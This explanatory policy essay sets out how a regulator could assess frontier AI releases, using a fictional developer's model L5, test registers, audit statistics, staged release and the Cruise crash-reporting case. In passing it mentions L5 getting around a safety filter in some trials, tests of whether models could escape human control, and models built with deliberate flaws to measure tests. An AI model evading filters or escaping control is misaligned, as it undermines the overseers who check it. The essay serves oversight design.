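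Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither prediction has been tested, but outsiders would struggle to detect interference because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August. The reviewers at NICE and the FDA also work with secret data, but they publish most of their reasoning.

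The centre is also small and unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April a new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director.

These are good reasons to doubt that the centre could take on the work SAFE describes next year, but weaker reasons to reject government testing altogether, since Congress could fix the funding and require publication. If each of the six companies in the accord needed an AAL-3 audit costing $5 million a year, the total would be $30 million. That is three times the centre's budget, but very little for companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A levy could pay for it without giving any company a say in who does the work.

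Speed is a harder problem, because a government test that takes two months will often finish after a release, and a rule that makes companies wait for it will delay good models as well as bad ones. The June order's 30-day limit keeps delays short, but it also lets a company wait out a difficult investigation. A regulator could allow limited release to continue while testers finish, as long as it had the power to reverse that decision.

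Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the exact questions in a test of hacking or weapons knowledge could help attackers, and developers could train their models on them. But the government can keep the questions secret and still publish the standard and the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order because the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes.

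The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres. These are independent institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that do long-term work for government agencies. They already have secure buildings and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They would assess the models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already uses outside assessors in this way when it approves cloud computing services.

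This is probably the quickest way to get more qualified testers who don't need a developer's goodwill, though the federation accepts that another assessor adds time and cost. It would do less to limit political pressure, because the Defense Department would designate the centres and might want a particular model approved. The department is both the centres' sponsor and a likely customer for the models. Long contracts and a right to publish an unclassified summary would give the centres some protection, and CAISSI or a private auditor could recheck a sample of their work. To hide a problem, a developer and a government department would then both have to influence the result, and they will sometimes want different things.

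### What should an agency make of companies that ask for regulation?

Some developers say they want legally required checks. OpenAI has supported the FRONTIER Act and has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

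David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The theory behind the charge is sound, since an established company can profit from a rule that costs it little and its smaller rivals a lot. A $1 million audit is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $10 million. Brundage and colleagues concede that some small companies might drop a product because they couldn't afford even a basic audit.

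The reply is that these rules can be aimed at the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues would cover only general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best, which excludes nearly all start-ups. California's law applies its strictest duties only to developers above a revenue threshold. Companies would also be unlikely to seek some of the proposals out of self-interest, since few want government staff in their offices or an official who can stop their most valuable project.

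Amodei's support is not clearly a statement against interest. A mandatory wait would delay Anthropic, but it would also stop rivals from using that time to catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but their agreement doesn't settle the matter, because all four run leading developers and could benefit from a rule that slowed newcomers.

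Sacks's charge applies at least as well to the voluntary system. Under the accord, the companies choose their auditors, set their own minimum standards and face no penalty, and they may yet write standards for the whole industry. An agency can look at who would pay for each provision, since a company's support for regulation doesn't show whether a rule is good. It could also ask each developer that favours outside audits whether it would accept an auditor who is assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and whose work is rechecked by someone else. A developer that only wants a favourable report has much more reason to refuse these terms than one that seeks credibility.

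## How should a regulator work through a developer's application?

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional developer, accepts an auditor assigned by the agency and applies to release its newest model, L5. In this example, the law lets the agency approve L5 only if the expected benefit to the public exceeds the expected harm, and Larkfield bears the burden of proof.

Larkfield makes a need claim, that America needs L5 to keep its lead over China; a benefit claim, that L5 will help scientists and programmers work faster; and a safety claim, that L5 won't give serious help to anyone making a biological weapon. Need isn't a criterion under the law, so the agency should set the need claim aside, just as FMCSA couldn't waive a safety rule because drivers were scarce. If Larkfield thinks the lead is valuable to the public, it can estimate that value and defend the estimate as a benefit claim.

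### Checking the evidence

The agency then needs a register of every test that Larkfield began. Larkfield has submitted 40 results, but the register lists 46 tests. Suppose a computer fault stopped three of the six tests missing from the submission, and in the other three L5 showed worrying knowledge of weapons before Larkfield changed the instructions and tried again. The results of those last three tests could change the agency's decision.

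The rule has to define what counts as a test, because a developer may run thousands of automatic checks a day. The agency could require Larkfield to register a test before running it if the test checks L5, or an earlier version of it, for a danger listed in the law. Larkfield's software could make the entries, and the agency could compare them with records of computing use.

Without such a duty, a company has a reason not to write down what it finds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quotes legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email about a design fault against them in court. The paper proposes letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of similar companies, so that keeping few records would no longer be the safe choice.

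For each result, the agency should ask whether Larkfield could have obtained the opposite result and reported it.

| Larkfield's evidence | Could it have obtained and reported the opposite? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A statement by its safety chief that L5 is safe | Hardly, since it would not then have applied | Almost none |
| A low score on a weapons test, with two hours allowed per task | Perhaps, if it had allowed more time or better tools | Little, until someone tries harder |
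| A low score on a test that the agency specified, with every run recorded | Yes | A lot |
| A report that L5 got around a safety filter in 3% of trials | Yes, and the opposite would have helped its case | A lot, as evidence of a problem |

After the results are in, the agency should pick a random sample of the tests for someone other than Larkfield to repeat. Suppose it picks eight of the 40. If ten of the 40 results couldn't be reproduced, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only one couldn't be reproduced, the chance is 20%, so the agency should also repeat the few tests on which the decision depends.

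The agency should also pay critics a fixed fee to challenge the application and give them access to its confidential parts, as NICE does. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) proposes similar terms for outside evaluators, who would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review. The review would cover whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagrees with the developer's risk estimate. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

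Finally, the agency should publish its reasons, including its calculation and the unfavourable tests. A company that wants to appeal also needs those reasons. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that US Senate negotiators have been drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court.

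One option in Anthropic's framework would limit the agency more tightly, allowing it to act only on listed failures, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect developers from arbitrary refusals. But if the evaluator was too lenient, the agency couldn't block a model based on its own calculation.

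### Is a passed test enough?

Suppose the agency starts by estimating a 5% chance that L5 has a serious flaw, based on similar models. This figure should vary between developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, rather than being fixed.

The agency can rely on Larkfield's own test or on an independent one. A sound model passes either test 95% of the time. A flawed model passes Larkfield's test 50% of the time and the independent test 10% of the time. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 models like L5, of which 500 are flawed.

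| Test | Sound models that pass | Flawed models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is flawed | Release is worthwhile if harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 9,500 | 500 | 5% | 19 times the benefit |
| Larkfield's | 9,025 | 250 | 2.7% | 36 times the benefit |
| Independent | 9,025 | 50 | 0.55% | About 180 times the benefit |

Suppose a sound model does one unit of good and a flawed one does 100 units of harm. If the agency releases every model that passes Larkfield's test, the public gains 9,025 units and loses 25,000. With the independent test, the gain is the same but the loss falls to 5,000. So only a pass on the independent test justifies releasing L5.

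The answer depends on the stakes. If a flawed model would do only 20 times as much harm as a sound one does good, Larkfield's test would be enough. If it would do 1,000 times as much, even the independent test would be too weak, and the agency would need one that flawed models pass less than 1.8% of the time. The answer also depends on how likely a flaw was before testing. When the harm is 100 times the benefit, Larkfield's test would be enough if that chance were 1% instead of 5%, but neither test would be enough if it were 20%.

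The ratio of harm to benefit is partly a value judgement, so the agency should publish it before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could choose whichever ratio produced the answer it wanted. The agency can measure the tests' error rates by building models with deliberate flaws and counting how many each test catches. If the independent test caught 29 out of 29, the agency could be 95% confident that models with such flaws pass it less than 10% of the time. But real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

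### Releasing L5 in stages

The agency could release L5 in stages rather than refuse it or release it to everyone at once. It could let Larkfield offer L5 to 10,000 vetted users for three months, and widen access only if the results are good. Even a trial this small can reveal common problems. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 each month would turn up about 30 times.

Rare harms are much harder to detect. If nothing serious happens in the trial's 30,000 user-months, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that serious incidents occur less than once in every 10,000 user-months. With 100 million users, that rate would still allow up to 10,000 incidents a month. Casper and his colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. At the same confidence level, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

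Vetted users are also less likely than the public to include criminals, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the public won't misuse the system. The agency should therefore collect data on warning signs that are more common than disasters, such as blocked requests for help with weapons. FMCSA missed a similar opportunity under the beacon waiver when it collected crash reports but not motorists' reactions.

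Staging works only if the agency can stop or reverse a release. Larkfield can switch L5 off while it runs on the company's own computers. If Larkfield publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The agency should judge such a release as if it were the final stage.

The rules must also cover late reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal system in which the government's evaluator couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Such a requirement works only if the agency has enough staff to finish on time. A late review of L5 could instead trigger the limited trial.

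### What should an omission cost?

All of this depends on Larkfield handing over complete records. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, didn't do so after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

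Cruise briefed several agencies the day after the crash. More than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, already knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The firm found that senior staff were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. They planned to show the video of the crash rather than describe it, but poor internet connections disrupted playback in several meetings, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud.

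California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, gives a harsher account in its *Order of Suspension* (2023). The DMV says the footage Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish for certain which version of the footage Cruise had played.

Federal rules required Cruise to describe what happened after the crash as well as before it. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and its ten-day report didn't correct the omission, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. But Cruise had also given NHTSA the full video, and NHTSA discovered the omission by watching it. The DMV then heard about the dragging from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA.

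| Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, a plan to correct its reporting, and at least two years of closer oversight |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000, and a criminal charge that they can revive if Cruise breaks a three-year agreement |

The utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million. Losing the permit mattered far more, but the DMV suspended it partly because it judged the cars unsafe, so that loss wasn't purely a punishment for the omission. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Fortune, 2024).

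A small fine may not deter a large company. Suppose that reporting a failed test would cost Larkfield $100 million in lost sales, and that the agency would discover a hidden one half the time. If Larkfield lost only the same $100 million when caught, hiding the test would cost it $50 million on average, half as much as reporting it. The agency would need to add a fine of at least $100 million to remove the advantage of hiding the test. If it discovered only one hidden test in ten, the fine would have to be at least $900 million.

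Better detection is therefore valuable. Cruise's own video showed that its report was incomplete, so an agency should demand raw records as well as summaries. Anthropic's framework would help with the size of the penalty by making fines for unreported incidents rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

The agency also shouldn't have to prove that an omission was deliberate. Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. It interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. A rule that penalises any important omission, and deliberate ones more heavily, would let an agency act before a dispute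 about intent is resolved.

### What does delay cost?

People who would benefit from a good product go without it while an agency checks it. The best evidence on the harm from this delay comes from medicines. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that about 40 new drugs a year reached the American market before the 1962 amendments to US drug law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Other countries also had fewer new drugs in those years, so the stricter law probably caused only part of the fall.

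In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Review times roughly halved over the decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data.

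These results are a good reason to hire enough reviewers, which can shorten the wait without lowering the standard of proof, but a weaker reason to skip the review. Suppose the independent test takes two months and L5 will be out of date in a year, so waiting loses a sixth of L5's benefit. In the example of 10,000 models, the gain from sound models falls from 9,025 units to about 7,520, which still exceeds the 5,000 units of harm. Waiting for the independent test is better than releasing L5 based on Larkfield's test if a flaw would do more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a sound model does good.

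Another drawback of strictness is that 475 sound models fail the independent test, along with 450 flawed ones, so more than half of the models that fail are sound. Larkfield should be able to challenge a failure and ask for another test, as long as the register includes both attempts.

### Must an agency wait for proof of harm?

Some people would reverse the burden of proof and allow L5's release unless somebody has proved it dangerous. In 2024, members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill partly on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. A much-discussed article from the same year argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before making major policy commitments to address it.

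Casper and his colleagues reply that such demands can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they work. Although ignorance about a risk can justify postponing a ban, it is a reason to introduce registration, incident reports and outside assessments sooner. They also point out that industries have often used calls for more research to delay action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to believe that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

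The tobacco comparison is useful but selective, because it uses warnings that we now know were right. A fair comparison would include warnings that turned out to be wrong. The claim that process rules cost little is truer of a register than of an outside audit.

The two sides agree on more than they appear to. The researchers who wrote the 2024 article have since joined others in recommending tests before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They also favour deciding in advance which evidence would trigger which response. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if a test finds it.

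The remaining disagreement is about whether to block a model when the evidence is thin. If L5 has passed only Larkfield's test, nobody has proved that it is flawed, and it probably isn't. A rule that required proof of harm would allow the release, even though the expected harm would be nearly three times the expected benefit. When a mistake could do this much harm, the agency is right to make Larkfield supply better evidence.

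### Do warnings deserve the same scrutiny?

People who warn about AI can also gain from being believed. In June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alarm can also bring campaign groups donations and members.

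An agency should therefore put the same questions to Larkfield's opponents. Suppose a campaign group submits a demonstration in which L5 helps to plan a biological attack. The agency should ask who paid for the work, how many attempts the group made, and whether it would have reported a failure. One success in 1,000 attempts is still evidence that L5 can help plan an attack, but the 999 failures affect how worried the agency should be. Independent testers should try to repeat the result.

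An uncertain warning can justify a delay. Suppose critics can produce a demonstration this convincing for 60% of flawed models and 3% of sound ones. If L5 has passed the independent test, the demonstration raises the chance of a serious flaw from 0.55% to about 10%. L5 is still probably sound, but when the harm is 100 times the benefit, the agency shouldn't release it if the chance of a serious flaw is above about 1%. If the harm were only five times the benefit, the agency could release L5 despite the warning. A letter from a group that opposes every release wouldn't change the chance of a flaw.
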